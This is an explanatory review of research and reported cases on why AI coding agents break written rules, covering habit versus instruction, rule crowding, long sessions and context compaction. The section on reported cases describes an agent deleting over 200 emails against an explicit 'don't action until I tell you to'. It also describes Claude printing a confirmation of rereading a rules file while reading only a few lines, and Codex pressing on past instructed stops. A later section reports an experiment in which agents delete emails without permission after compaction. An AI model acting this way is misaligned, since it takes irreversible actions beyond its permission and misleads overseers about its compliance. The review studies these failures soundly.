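A small language model first extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files. The researchers judged 6,552 of these to be direct, concrete and checkable. For each one, a second model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and invented ten pairs of commits, each with one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.

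They then ran each script only on commits that changed a relevant type of file. Without this filter, a rule about Python names could count as followed in a commit that contained no Python. About half the rules had no relevant commit, which left 2,053 rules and 18,594 checks.

On average, agents kept a rule in 59.8% of the relevant commits. But they always kept 54.4% of the rules, never kept 37.3%, and sometimes kept the other 8.3%. This split is partly due to small samples. Half the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, and the 540 rules with just one could only score 0% or 100%. Even among rules with at least five relevant commits, though, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other.

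Compliance also varied with the type of rule. These are the eight types with at least 40 rules checked:

| Type of rule | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
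| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

When the researchers excluded rules with few relevant commits, only the difference between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant. The low score for development process, which includes commit message formatting, is uncertain because it is based on too little evidence.

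Copilot followed rules at an average rate of 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained in the stricter analysis, but its lead over Codex did not. The agents worked on different projects under different kinds of rules, so these figures don't establish which agent follows instructions best.

The checking scripts are a bigger problem. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of them, only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their rule. The most common mistake was treating an example as a requirement. For example, if a context file illustrated a naming convention with a particular filename, the script might accept only that filename. Such a script could fail every commit even if the agents had followed the convention.

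The scripts also examined whole files, so an old violation could count against an agent each time it edited the file. But 62.3% of the scripts returned a pass when a commit contained nothing relevant, and the filter may not have caught every such case, so Voria and colleagues describe their non-compliance rate as a minimum. Overly strict scripts push the rate up, however, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't determine the net effect. The 37.3% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of rules that agents ignore.

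The study also doesn't show what agents would have done without the rules. An agent that never read its context file would always keep the rules that matched its defaults and always break the others, which would produce a similar split. The split is therefore consistent with widespread substitution but doesn't demonstrate it. In Xu and Wu's experiments, however, agents usually followed their context files, which is evidence that they don't simply ignore them.

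*ContextCov* (2026), which describes a tool for enforcing context files, gives an example of a rule that could easily end up in the "never" group. The developers of the code editor VS Code ask for no parentheses around a single parameter in a certain kind of short function. Many other projects include them, so an agent may have learned to write them from its training data. The resulting code would work but break the rule every time. *ContextCov* adds that agents often copy patterns from the surrounding code even when these conflict with the written standard, so training isn't the only possible explanation.

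### Reported cases

Voria and colleagues could check only what was visible in a commit, so they could not check many rules about how an agent behaves while it works, such as when to stop. The evidence on those rules is mostly individual reports.

In the thread *Agents refusing to follow instructions*, a Cursor user complained that an agent told to do phase 1 went on to phases 2 and 3. The user estimated that the agent ignored about 30% of requests to stop after a step, and said it had behaved properly until about 48 hours earlier. The case is fairly weak evidence of a broken rule, because "Do phase 1" doesn't explicitly say to stop afterward. Cursor's staff suggested adding "Do NOT proceed to phase 2."

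Another Cursor thread, *5.3 Codex ignore instructions in rules and plan asking it to stop*, describes a clearer violation. The user had told GPT Codex 5.3 in both the rules and the plan to pause after each phase, but it tried to carry out the whole plan each time. According to the user, the model responded that it had been instructed to "complete all tasks", and the user asked whether this came from the harness. Cursor's staff called the behavior a known issue with some models but didn't identify the source of that instruction. The user later reported that the problem had stopped, apparently after an update.

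Sudden changes like these may come from the product rather than the model. Anthropic traced a wave of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three product changes. One was an instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it reduced coding quality, and the company withdrew it after four days. At first, the company did not reproduce the reported problems in its tests or its own use of the product.

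In a better-documented failure to stop, an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) quotes the instruction: "don't action until I tell you to." A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows the agent running deletion commands, one labeled "Nuclear option", while Yue asked what it was doing. The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, and the trouble began when Yue connected it to a larger one, so a fixed habit of deleting without permission is an unlikely explanation.

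An agent can satisfy a check and still defeat its purpose. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a programmer describes a hook that periodically told Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then print "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude opened the right file and printed the line each time, so a test that looked only for that line would have passed. But Claude limited how much it read. On seven successive occasions it read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, at times skipping at least four-fifths of the file. The instruction never said to read the whole file, so Claude arguably broke no explicit constraint, although the printed line was misleading. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the partial reading was a fault or a sensible way to avoid repeated work.

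Published cases about intervals are scarcer, and the clearest one comes from a harness. Claude Code has a command, /loop, that repeats a request on a schedule. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude converts the user's interval into a cron schedule and confirms the timing. Cron works in whole minutes, so the command rounds seconds up to the next minute, according to rickhigh's guide *Claude Code*. Someone who asked for a queue reading every 45 seconds would get one every 60, or 21 readings in 20 minutes instead of 27. Claude tells the user which interval it chose, so the override isn't silent. The limit is still easy to overlook. The same guide recommends a fixed interval for checking a service every thirty seconds, which the command would turn into once a minute.

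## First view: learned habits outweigh the stated rule

A model that was asked for 45-second waits but writes growing ones may have processed the number correctly. On this view, its training included so many polling scripts with growing waits that the instruction makes them less likely but not rare. If so, the model would break a rule more often when the behavior it forbids is more common.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training makes common continuations more likely, and an instruction in the prompt changes the same probabilities. On this view, neither automatically takes priority, so a model can understand a rule, respond to it and still break it, without forgetting the rule or deciding that the user was mistaken.

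### An instruction as a shift in the odds

Log-odds make this idea precise. If a model does its default with probability p, the log-odds of the default are:

L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which means that p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive values favor the default. The scale suits language models because they score each candidate token, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one token against the other.

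As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an instruction lowers the log-odds of any default by 5, which divides the odds by about 148.

| Log-odds of the default without the rule | How often it appears without the rule | How often it appears with the rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| +7 | 99.9% | 88% |
| +4 | 98.2% | 27% |
| +1 | 73% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% |

A default that started at +4 still appears 27% of the time, while one that started at +1 appears less than 2% of the time. The same model could therefore break the 45-second rule in about a quarter of its scripts but almost always wait for three empty readings, even though both instructions were equally strong.

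The table also shows a limit of testing without the rule. A default at +4 has about a 70% chance of appearing in all of 20 such runs, and a default at +7 has a 98% chance. A tester who saw growing waits in all 20 runs couldn't tell whether the model, when given the rule, would break it in a quarter of runs or in most.

If this view is right, wording should matter most when habit and instruction are nearly balanced. Lowering the log-odds of a default by 1 takes its probability from 50% to 27%, but only from 98% to 95%. The experiments in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* fit this prediction. In one test, Qwen3.5 models had to report the opposite of the true sentiment of sentences from financial news, with three wordings of the instruction. The smallest model still gave the true sentiment in 98% of the cases it could classify correctly, and the largest in 2%, with little difference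 between wordings. The second-largest averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across wordings, so whether it followed the instruction depended largely on the phrasing.

An instruction can also override a habit. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another and measured how the probabilities of both words changed. If "letter" now means "mouse", for example, a sentence that begins "The cat chased the tiny gray" should end with "letter". Across 870 pairs of words, the average probability of the instructed word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the usual word fell from 18% to 2%. Taken at face value, these rounded averages mean that the usual word went from at least 35 times as likely as the instructed one to about a thirtieth as likely. This is a shift of about 7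 in log-odds, so the 5 in the illustration is plausible. But the result comes from one model and an artificial task, and there is no reason to expect every instruction to have the same effect.

### Do larger models have stronger habits?

Much of the early evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Three of the winning tasks gave instructions that conflicted with a learned habit. In Redefine, the model had to answer a question using a new value for a familiar symbol, such as 462 for π. In Memo Trap, it had to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. In Resisting Correction, it had to repeat a sentence exactly, including errors such as "prios" for "priors".

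People find these tasks easy, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every sample they checked. But larger models were more likely than smaller ones to use the symbol's ordinary meaning, finish the real quotation or correct the typo. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model draws on both its training text and the prompt, and that larger models rely more on the training text when the two conflict. The contest scored these tasks by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so it measured the balance between habit and instruction quite directly.

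However, most of the models in the contest had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The trend also reversed on several prize tasks, where the performance of Google's PaLM models fell with size but rose again in the largest. Even so, GPT-4 corrected the spelling error in one published example from Resisting Correction.

Among models trained to follow instructions, size now seems to help. The Qwen3.5 models in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* ranged from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In one test they had to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a passage. The failure rate measures how often they gave the right answer anyway:

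Failure rate = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) ÷ (questions answered correctly under the standard instruction)

The failure rates count only questions that the model can answer, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for obedience. From the smallest model to the largest, they were 95.7%, 98.0%, 80.7%, 25.1% and 4.2%. On one set of arithmetic problems, where the models had to return twice the correct answer, the failure rate instead rose from 5.2% for the second-largest model to 17.7% for the largest.

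Both trends make sense if larger models acquire stronger habits and also respond more strongly to instructions. Training after the text-prediction stage would then largely determine which effect is greater. Camassa and Shiller, whose main experiment appears below, have some evidence for this. They compared versions of OLMo 3.1 from three stages of its later training and found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, helped it most to keep to an instruction. The 2023 results do not establish that more capable models are generally worse at following unusual rules.

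### Familiar symbols with new meanings

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding successor to Redefine. The researchers gave 11 models short programs, along with formal rules for what each operator does, and asked them to work out the final values of the variables. In one version, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another, they kept the ordinary operations but wrote them in characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen.

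This comparison helps separate habit from difficulty. In both versions the model must look up what the symbols mean, but only the exchanged operators have a familiar meaning that competes with the rule. The table shows the percentage of 162 human-written programs that each of five of the models got right under one of the two notations for the rules.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
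|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

For every model except Gemini-2.5-pro, the exchanged meanings hurt performance far more than the unfamiliar symbols did. Misreading the notation is unlikely to explain this, because in a separate multiple-choice test most of the models matched formal rules, including the altered ones, to plain-language descriptions almost perfectly.

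Models could get these low scores even if they only occasionally fell back on the usual meanings, because one slip can spoil a program's final result. The programs took a median of 20 steps to run. If every step used an exchanged operator and a model applied its new meaning correctly 95% of the time, it would get only 36% of 20-step programs right. On much longer, machine-generated programs, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with exchanged meanings.

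Habit strength can't explain all of the variation, though. When the rules swapped the meanings of symbols, the model QwQ 32B scored 71% with the rules in one notation and 7% with them in the other, more detailed one. With the usual meanings, it scored 98% in both. The habit of reading "+" as addition was presumably equally strong in each case, so the difference must come from how well the model used the rules.

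Models can also follow a learned habit when they recognize a familiar problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes trivial questions written to resemble famous puzzles. One says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often remarked on the resemblance to the birthday paradox and started on its elaborate solution. Adding irrelevant material generally improved accuracy, which would be surprising if the questions were simply hard. The extra material probably made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

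### Invented languages and reversed games

If models could only reproduce familiar patterns, they should do very badly at writing in a language that nobody has used. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) with four models, one of them both with and without reasoning. They gave the models written descriptions of invented languages but no example text. One language consisted of letter pairs that are rare in English. In another, each sentence needed a second verb with an unrelated meaning, marked by the ending "-qw".

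The researchers compared writing in the language of rare letter pairs with two kinds of ordinary English story. When they simply asked for a story, the median share of rare pairs was zero. When the prompt for an ordinary story also listed the pairs, the share was between 0.2% and 2.1% in the three models whose output they analyzed most closely. When they asked for writing in the new language, the share rose to between 57% and 71%. Repeating material from the prompt can't explain that rise, because the last two prompts both included the list.

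All the models also produced some double verbs, and some translated English sentences into an invented language exactly as the answer key required. A version of Llama with no instruction training did worst, using almost no rare pairs. The small rise when the list was only mentioned shows that surface habits still had some effect, but they didn't determine what the models wrote.

A small departure from custom may be harder for a model to keep to than a large one, which would help reconcile these results with those for the exchanged operators. An invented language removes most of the familiar setting, much as the unfamiliar script does in the programs, whereas the exchanged operators leave everything else looking normal. The queue script is closer to the exchanged operators, because its connection code, loop and time limit are all standard and only the wait is unusual.

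However, a familiar setting is not enough to cause failure. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on naming the winner of a penalty shootout from its commentary, with altered rules such as a point for each miss or victory for the team with the lower score. The two reasoning models got every game right. The others averaged about 90%, but made more mistakes when the rules changed.

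Models that followed habit would have done much worse. The altered rule gave a point for each miss, so a model that counted hits would name the right result only when the teams tied, which happens in about a quarter of such games. The task was short, with five shots per team, and the prompt told the models to work through their reasoning. The altered rule was also central to the question, whereas a rule about waiting time in a coding task is a minor detail of a larger job.

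### Coding rules that go against custom

Ordinary programming instructions show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026; separate from Tang and colleagues' study of developer sessions) tested models on 12 coding tasks with six constraints each. Before the tests, Tang marked two constraints in each task as counter-intuitive because they ruled out the approach a model would probably take. One banned the usual Python tool for managing a queue, and another required analyzing code without the standard library for doing so. Models followed 99.8% of the conventional constraints and 90.5% of the counter-intuitive ones.

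The gap is solid evidence that models more often break rules that go against custom, but most of it comes from two tasks that required them to put a web page's styling in separate files known as CSS Modules. In 36 of 42 cases, models instead wrote the styles directly into the page's code. They broke the other counter-intuitive constraints in only 10 of 452 checks, a compliance rate of about 98%.

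One of the styling tasks was also unfair because it required both CSS Modules and a single file for all the code, which are incompatible. Tang attributes five failures to this conflict and most of the rest to habit, but every run included both constraints, so a model that wrote the styles into the page may have been choosing the single-file rule over CSS Modules. The second styling task, with 19 failures in 21 runs, is therefore better evidence.

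In a follow-up, Tang gave Anthropic's Claude Opus eight more counter-intuitive constraints, all unrelated to styling. The only one it broke was a ban on urllib, a Python library for working with web addresses, but it did so in all nine runs. The code fetched pages with a lower-level method, as instructed, but then imported part of urllib to split web addresses into their components. Habit is a plausible cause, because programmers use that function almost automatically. But the model may also have taken the ban to cover only fetching.

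Either way, someone who had marked all eight rules as equally risky would have been wrong about seven of them. A researcher's belief that a rule goes against custom is a weak guide to whether a model will break it, because the strength of the custom matters and researchers judge that poorly by intuition.

Tang also wrote every constraint in three ways, from full sentences to compact tags. This made almost no difference, with compliance with the counter-intuitive constraints between 89.5% and 91.5% in all three forms. The log-odds picture is consistent with both this result and the large effects of wording on the Qwen model. Models followed most of Tang's rules either nearly always or almost never, and when compliance is that far from 50%, a small change in an instruction's force has little effect.

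### Patterns set by the conversation

Habits can also come from outside training, because a model tends to continue whatever pattern it finds in the text it has already read, including its own earlier replies. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) sets this tendency against an instruction. In one test, the user asks for "USA" as the answer to every question. The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 prewritten replies in which the assistant answers "EU", and check whether the model's own next reply is "USA".

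Across the 13 models, average compliance in tests that called for a fixed phrase ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance had no clear relation to scores on standard measures of ability. After three contrary replies, only six of the models still followed the instruction more than half the time.

Some of the tests also varied whether the instruction agreed with the model's training. A user might ask for "The earth is round" after a history of "The earth is flat", or the other way around. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the requested phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and 6% of the time when it was false or expressed a dislike. In the second case, training and the pattern in the conversation both favored the phrase the user had not asked for. But the average gap across the 13 models was only 12 points, and for several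 it was close to zero. Llama 3.3 nearly always followed the instruction, and some other models nearly always followed the pattern, whatever the phrase.

These tests probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary work. Average compliance was 43% when the instruction called for varied text, such as translating into Russian after a history of French translations, compared with 27% for fixed phrases. A follow-up with three models suggested that the variety of the replies explained the difference. Compliance is higher still in real projects. In Xu and Wu's experiments, about 90% of the agents' choices followed the written convention, even though the existing code set a contrary pattern.

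Even a short pattern can override an instruction. In the word experiments, Goworek and Dubossarsky followed the instruction with a single sentence that used a word in its normal sense, such as "The mouse eats crumbs". That sentence made "mouse" the preferred ending again, though it had almost no effect when there was no instruction to undo. The model may have treated the sentence as a clue to what the user meant, which would be interpretation rather than habit.

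For agents, this could mean that one lapse makes the next more likely. An agent that once waits 60 seconds instead of 45 leaves an example of the wrong interval in its own record, and it reads that record before every later step. None of these experiments tests this directly, because the researchers wrote the contrary replies themselves.

### Which rules fail, and in which runs

Learned habits explain well which rules models are likely to break. They account for why models comply less with against-prior rules in Harness-IF, why results differ between exchanged operators and unfamiliar symbols, and why Claude Opus broke one ban every time while keeping seven others. A theory that models make errors at the same rate on every instruction would predict none of these differences.

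Models usually follow the stated rule even when it conflicts with a learned habit, so "outweigh" is too strong. The models in Harness-IF followed about 72% of against-prior rules on average, and those in Tang's study followed more than 90% of the counter-intuitive ones. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a strong habit makes failure more likely, and that for a few rules it makes failure the usual result.

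The view also risks explaining any result, because a defender can adjust its estimate of the habit's strength or the instruction's force afterward. To test the view properly, a researcher must first measure the same model's default in runs without the rule, then predict which rules will fail. Few of these studies do that. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* comes closest, because it first confirms that each model gives the standard answer to the same question.

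Habit is much less helpful in explaining why a model follows a rule in one run and breaks it in the next, since the training and the instruction are the same in both. In the log-odds picture, a default with a 27% chance will appear in some runs and not in others, and the difference between runs is luck.

It is unclear whether rule-breaking depends mainly on the rule or varies from one attempt to the next. In Voria and colleagues' study of context files, 86.2% of the rules with at least five relevant commits were either always kept or always broken. An agent that broke a rule 27% of the time, independently in each commit, would produce a uniform record over five commits only about 21% of the time. So the outcome may depend mostly on the rule, as the habit view predicts, although faulty checking scripts would also produce uniform records. In Harness-IF, a model's score on the same task with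 the same rules differed considerably between attempts, which suggests the opposite.

Part of that variation could come from chance choices early in a response. If a model happens to begin the queue script by setting the interval to 45, the familiar next step is a loop with a fixed wait. If it begins by setting a delay of 1 second, the familiar next step is to double it. The model would then finish whichever script it had started out of habit, following the user's instruction in one run but not in the other.

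## Second view: the rule loses force among many rules, in long sessions, or where it needs a counter or a clock

If a stated rule stops influencing a model, the model follows its default. On this view, the model falls back on growing waits because the 45-second rule is one of dozens, appeared hours ago in the session, or depends on a count or a time that the model can't track, and not because it prefers growing waits to 45-second ones.

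This view would explain why a model keeps a rule in one setting and breaks it in another, which habit alone doesn't explain. It also makes the risky prediction that a model will nearly always keep a rule that is short, recent, easy to track and the only one given.

### How small failure rates add up

If a model keeps each of 20 rules 95% of the time, independently, it keeps all 20 in only 36% of attempts:

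0.95 × 0.95 × … (20 times) = 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows every rule 60% of the time when there are 10 and 13% of the time when there are 40. This drop doesn't require any rule to lose force, because the model still follows each one as often as it would alone. To support the view that rules lose force, a study has to show that the model follows individual rules less often as others are added.

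Independence is only an approximation. Rules can interfere with each other, as when a word limit leaves little room for required words. Failures can also share a cause. An agent that never opens its context file may break several of the file's rules at once, so the failures fall in fewer runs and more runs are perfect than the formula predicts.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the assumption by giving models up to ten compatible rules for the same writing task. They predicted how often a model would keep all of its rules by multiplying its success rates on the individual rules. For ten rules, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they had measured those rates one rule at a time, but by only 2 when they had measured them with the other rules present. In this test, then, success on one rule was roughly independent of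 success on the others, but rules were harder to keep together than alone.

However, a rule can become harder to follow even if the model hasn't forgotten it. In a companion test on Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a line-length limit 99% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 97% and 2%. One of the other rules was to add a license notice, and the models may have broken the limit by pasting in long lines of legal text.

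### Tests with many rules

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer models with 10 to 160 rules for a short essay. Every set included the same five rules about the essay's form, such as an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table compares the share of Claude Sonnet 5's essays that followed every rule with the share expected from compounding alone if the model still followed each rule about 99.4% of the time, as it did with 10 rules.

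| Number of rules | Perfect essays predicted by compounding | Perfect essays by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 88% | 75% |
| 40 | 77% | 24% |
| 80 | 60% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 must have kept individual rules less reliably as the list grew, even though the added rules were the easier kind. The other four models also wrote almost no perfect essays at 80 rules. But some of these failures may have come from the rules interfering with each other, since a short essay has little room for dozens of required words.

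*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoided that problem by using rules that can't interfere with each other. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, or about half as many rules when every word in the text needed replacing. This is cleaner evidence that the number of rules alone can make a model follow them less reliably, although it comes from a single model.

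Kutomanov also reviews IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68%, and when the list was long, most errors were omissions. This fits the view well, because without the rule the model would usually have left the word out.

However, the queue request contains only four rules. If GPT-4o mini can handle dozens, the number of rules alone is a poor explanation for growing waits in a short script. It is a better explanation when an agent starts work with a system prompt, several context files and a long list of tool descriptions.

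### OctoBench

In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that situation with 217 coding tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). The rules came from sources such as system prompts, project files, tool descriptions, saved memory and the user's messages. To list them, the researchers had a reference agent attempt each task 16 times and used GPT-5.1 to turn the records into yes-or-no checks, which people then helped to review. This produced 7,098 checks, about 33 per task.

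Three judge models scored eight agents' full records of work. On average, the agents passed 79.8% to 85.6% of the checks that applied, but they passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was best on both measures. On a sample of about 200 checks, human experts agreed with the judge models' verdict 81.5% of the time and with each other 91% of the time.

These scores also show that the compounding formula can be very misleading. If Opus 4.5 passed each of 33 checks independently 85.6% of the time, it would complete about 0.6% of tasks perfectly, but it completed 28.1%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in some tasks. Perhaps those tasks contained rules that the model nearly always broke, or one wrong action made it fail several checks. If crowding had weakened every rule equally, the failures would have been more evenly spread.

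Most agents were less likely to complete a task perfectly when the run took more turns, with Opus 4.5 again the exception. Ding and colleagues suggest that the other models suffer from "context fatigue". But harder tasks take more turns, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to break a rule, so the trend would probably appear even if no rule lost force.

Models have trouble following long instructions even at the start of a session. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark whose instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly.

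### Long conversations

*SEQUOR* offers better evidence that models follow a rule less reliably as a conversation goes on, because its simulated 50-turn conversations can hold the number of rules constant. It also excludes any rule that models tended to satisfy without being told, so the remaining rules all go against the models' usual behavior.

When the user stated one such rule in the first turn, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% by the last turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of them, lost at most about 12%. In other conversations, the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even though the conversation had grown longer, and then fell again, often faster than before. Accuracy thus seems to depend on how long ago the user stated the rule, rather than on the length of the conversation.

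Part of the decline could come from models repeating their own earlier violations of the rule. Also, when a conversation exceeded a model's length limit, the researchers kept only the most recent part, so in some cases the model may no longer have had the rule.

Accuracy falls much more steeply in conversations that accumulate rules, but this decline combines individual rules losing force with the model having more rules to follow at once. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% in the first turn to 40% in the tenth as constraints accumulated. If every turn added one constraint and the model kept each one 93% of the time, accuracy would fall to 48% by the tenth turn even if no constraint lost force.

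### When a summary leaves out the rule

In a long session, a rule can disappear from the text the model reads. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches that limit, the harness typically starts a process called compaction: it asks a model to summarize the work so far, deletes the old text and lets the agent continue from the summary. If the summary of the queue job gives the latest count and the start time but not the interval, the agent has to choose an interval itself.

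Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often summaries left out three rules in a programming task. The agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, using the internet, or deriving its version from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

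A summary tends to keep what the agent needs to continue the task, and the agent can continue without a rule about how to work, such as "every 45 seconds". Salle and colleagues found the same tendency in 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, one of the collections that Tang and colleagues used. Summaries omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

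The loss is also hard to notice, because in the controlled tests Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks no matter how often the harness summarized their work. A missing rule does not explain every violation, because agents that cheated on the programming task had started before the first summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether losing a rule changes behavior by recreating the kind of accident that happened to Summer Yue's inbox. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before its context was summarized. Afterward, a user message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

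The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Agents deleted something in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the rule survived (8%). A summary that omitted the rule is therefore a plausible explanation for Yue's case, but the experiment can't establish what happened there.

*Governance Decay* (2026) isolates the cause more directly. A GLM model never broke a policy that was in its context. It broke the policy in 60% of runs when the researchers gave it a summary that left the policy out, and in none when they put the policy back into the same summary. According to the paper, losing a policy this way can be worse than never stating it, because the summary makes the forbidden step look like a normal part of the pending task. If so, the agent isn't simply returning to its default, and a test that withholds the rule from the start would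 underestimate the risk.

When a summary drops the rule, the agent no longer has it in context, so it is misleading to say the agent ignored it. The fault lies with the model that wrote the summary, which is often the same model, and with the harness for not keeping the user's words anywhere else.

### Position and role

Rules that stay in the text may still gain or lose force depending on where they are. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as two different naming styles for the same data. They kept the wording fixed and changed only the instructions' order, their chat role, and the label identifying their source.

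When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the earlier one only 23% to 63% of the time. An early position therefore weakens a rule mainly when a later message conflicts with it.

Putting an instruction in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages, did not reliably protect it. When an instruction at the start of the system prompt conflicted with later ones, the Qwen models usually followed the later ones, while the two gpt-oss models usually followed the system prompt when they took an action. In tasks about choosing tools and writing files, every model obeyed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when the same text was in an opening user message labeled as the operator's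 policy.

These results, like Harness-IF's ordering of instruction sources, concern conflicts between instructions, so they show only indirectly how well a rule competes with a default. Eliav's test has no such conflict, and the best location for the rules depended on the model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash.

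### Waiting, counting and stopping

An agent that watches the queue itself has a different problem, because a model processes tokens and doesn't directly perceive how much time passes while it writes (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). It can learn the time only from its text, such as a timestamp or the output of a clock command. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents' decisions about when to use tools don't match people's sense of how much time has passed.

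A model has no built-in counter either. The agent can apply the rule about three empty readings in a row by looking at its last three results, but to know how long it has been watching, it must find the starting time or keep a running total. Tracking gets much harder with more values. In an experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models read a stream of updates and then had to give the latest value of every item. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two items and scored below 5% with 46, though the text was the same length. The queue job needs only two or three values, so this limit shouldn't matter much.

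The evidence on exact counts is mixed. Both models in the line-length example usually broke the limit once five other rules were present. In Harness-IF, however, agents kept quantitative limits more often than any other type of rule. A coding agent can run a program to do the counting, and many limits are loose enough to keep without counting.

An agent can hand over the waiting in the same way, by running a command that sleeps for 45 seconds. But the agent also needs time to read each result and issue the next command. If that takes 10 seconds, the readings come every 55 seconds, and the user gets 22 of them in 20 minutes instead of 27. A careful agent would check the clock and shorten each sleep. This delay doesn't excuse an agent that sets the sleep to 60 seconds, since it only had to write 45 instead.

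The same is true of an agent that writes a script. The computer's clock measures the wait and a variable counts the empty readings, so the model doesn't have to track time or keep count itself.

Few published tests measure whether agents keep an interval or stop on a stated condition. The closest is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tests total working time. The researchers ended each of 222 tasks with a short instruction to work for a full period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times with different periods, typically four times longer at each step. The agents could check a clock. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested period.

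| Model | On time | Too short | Too long | Typical miss | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
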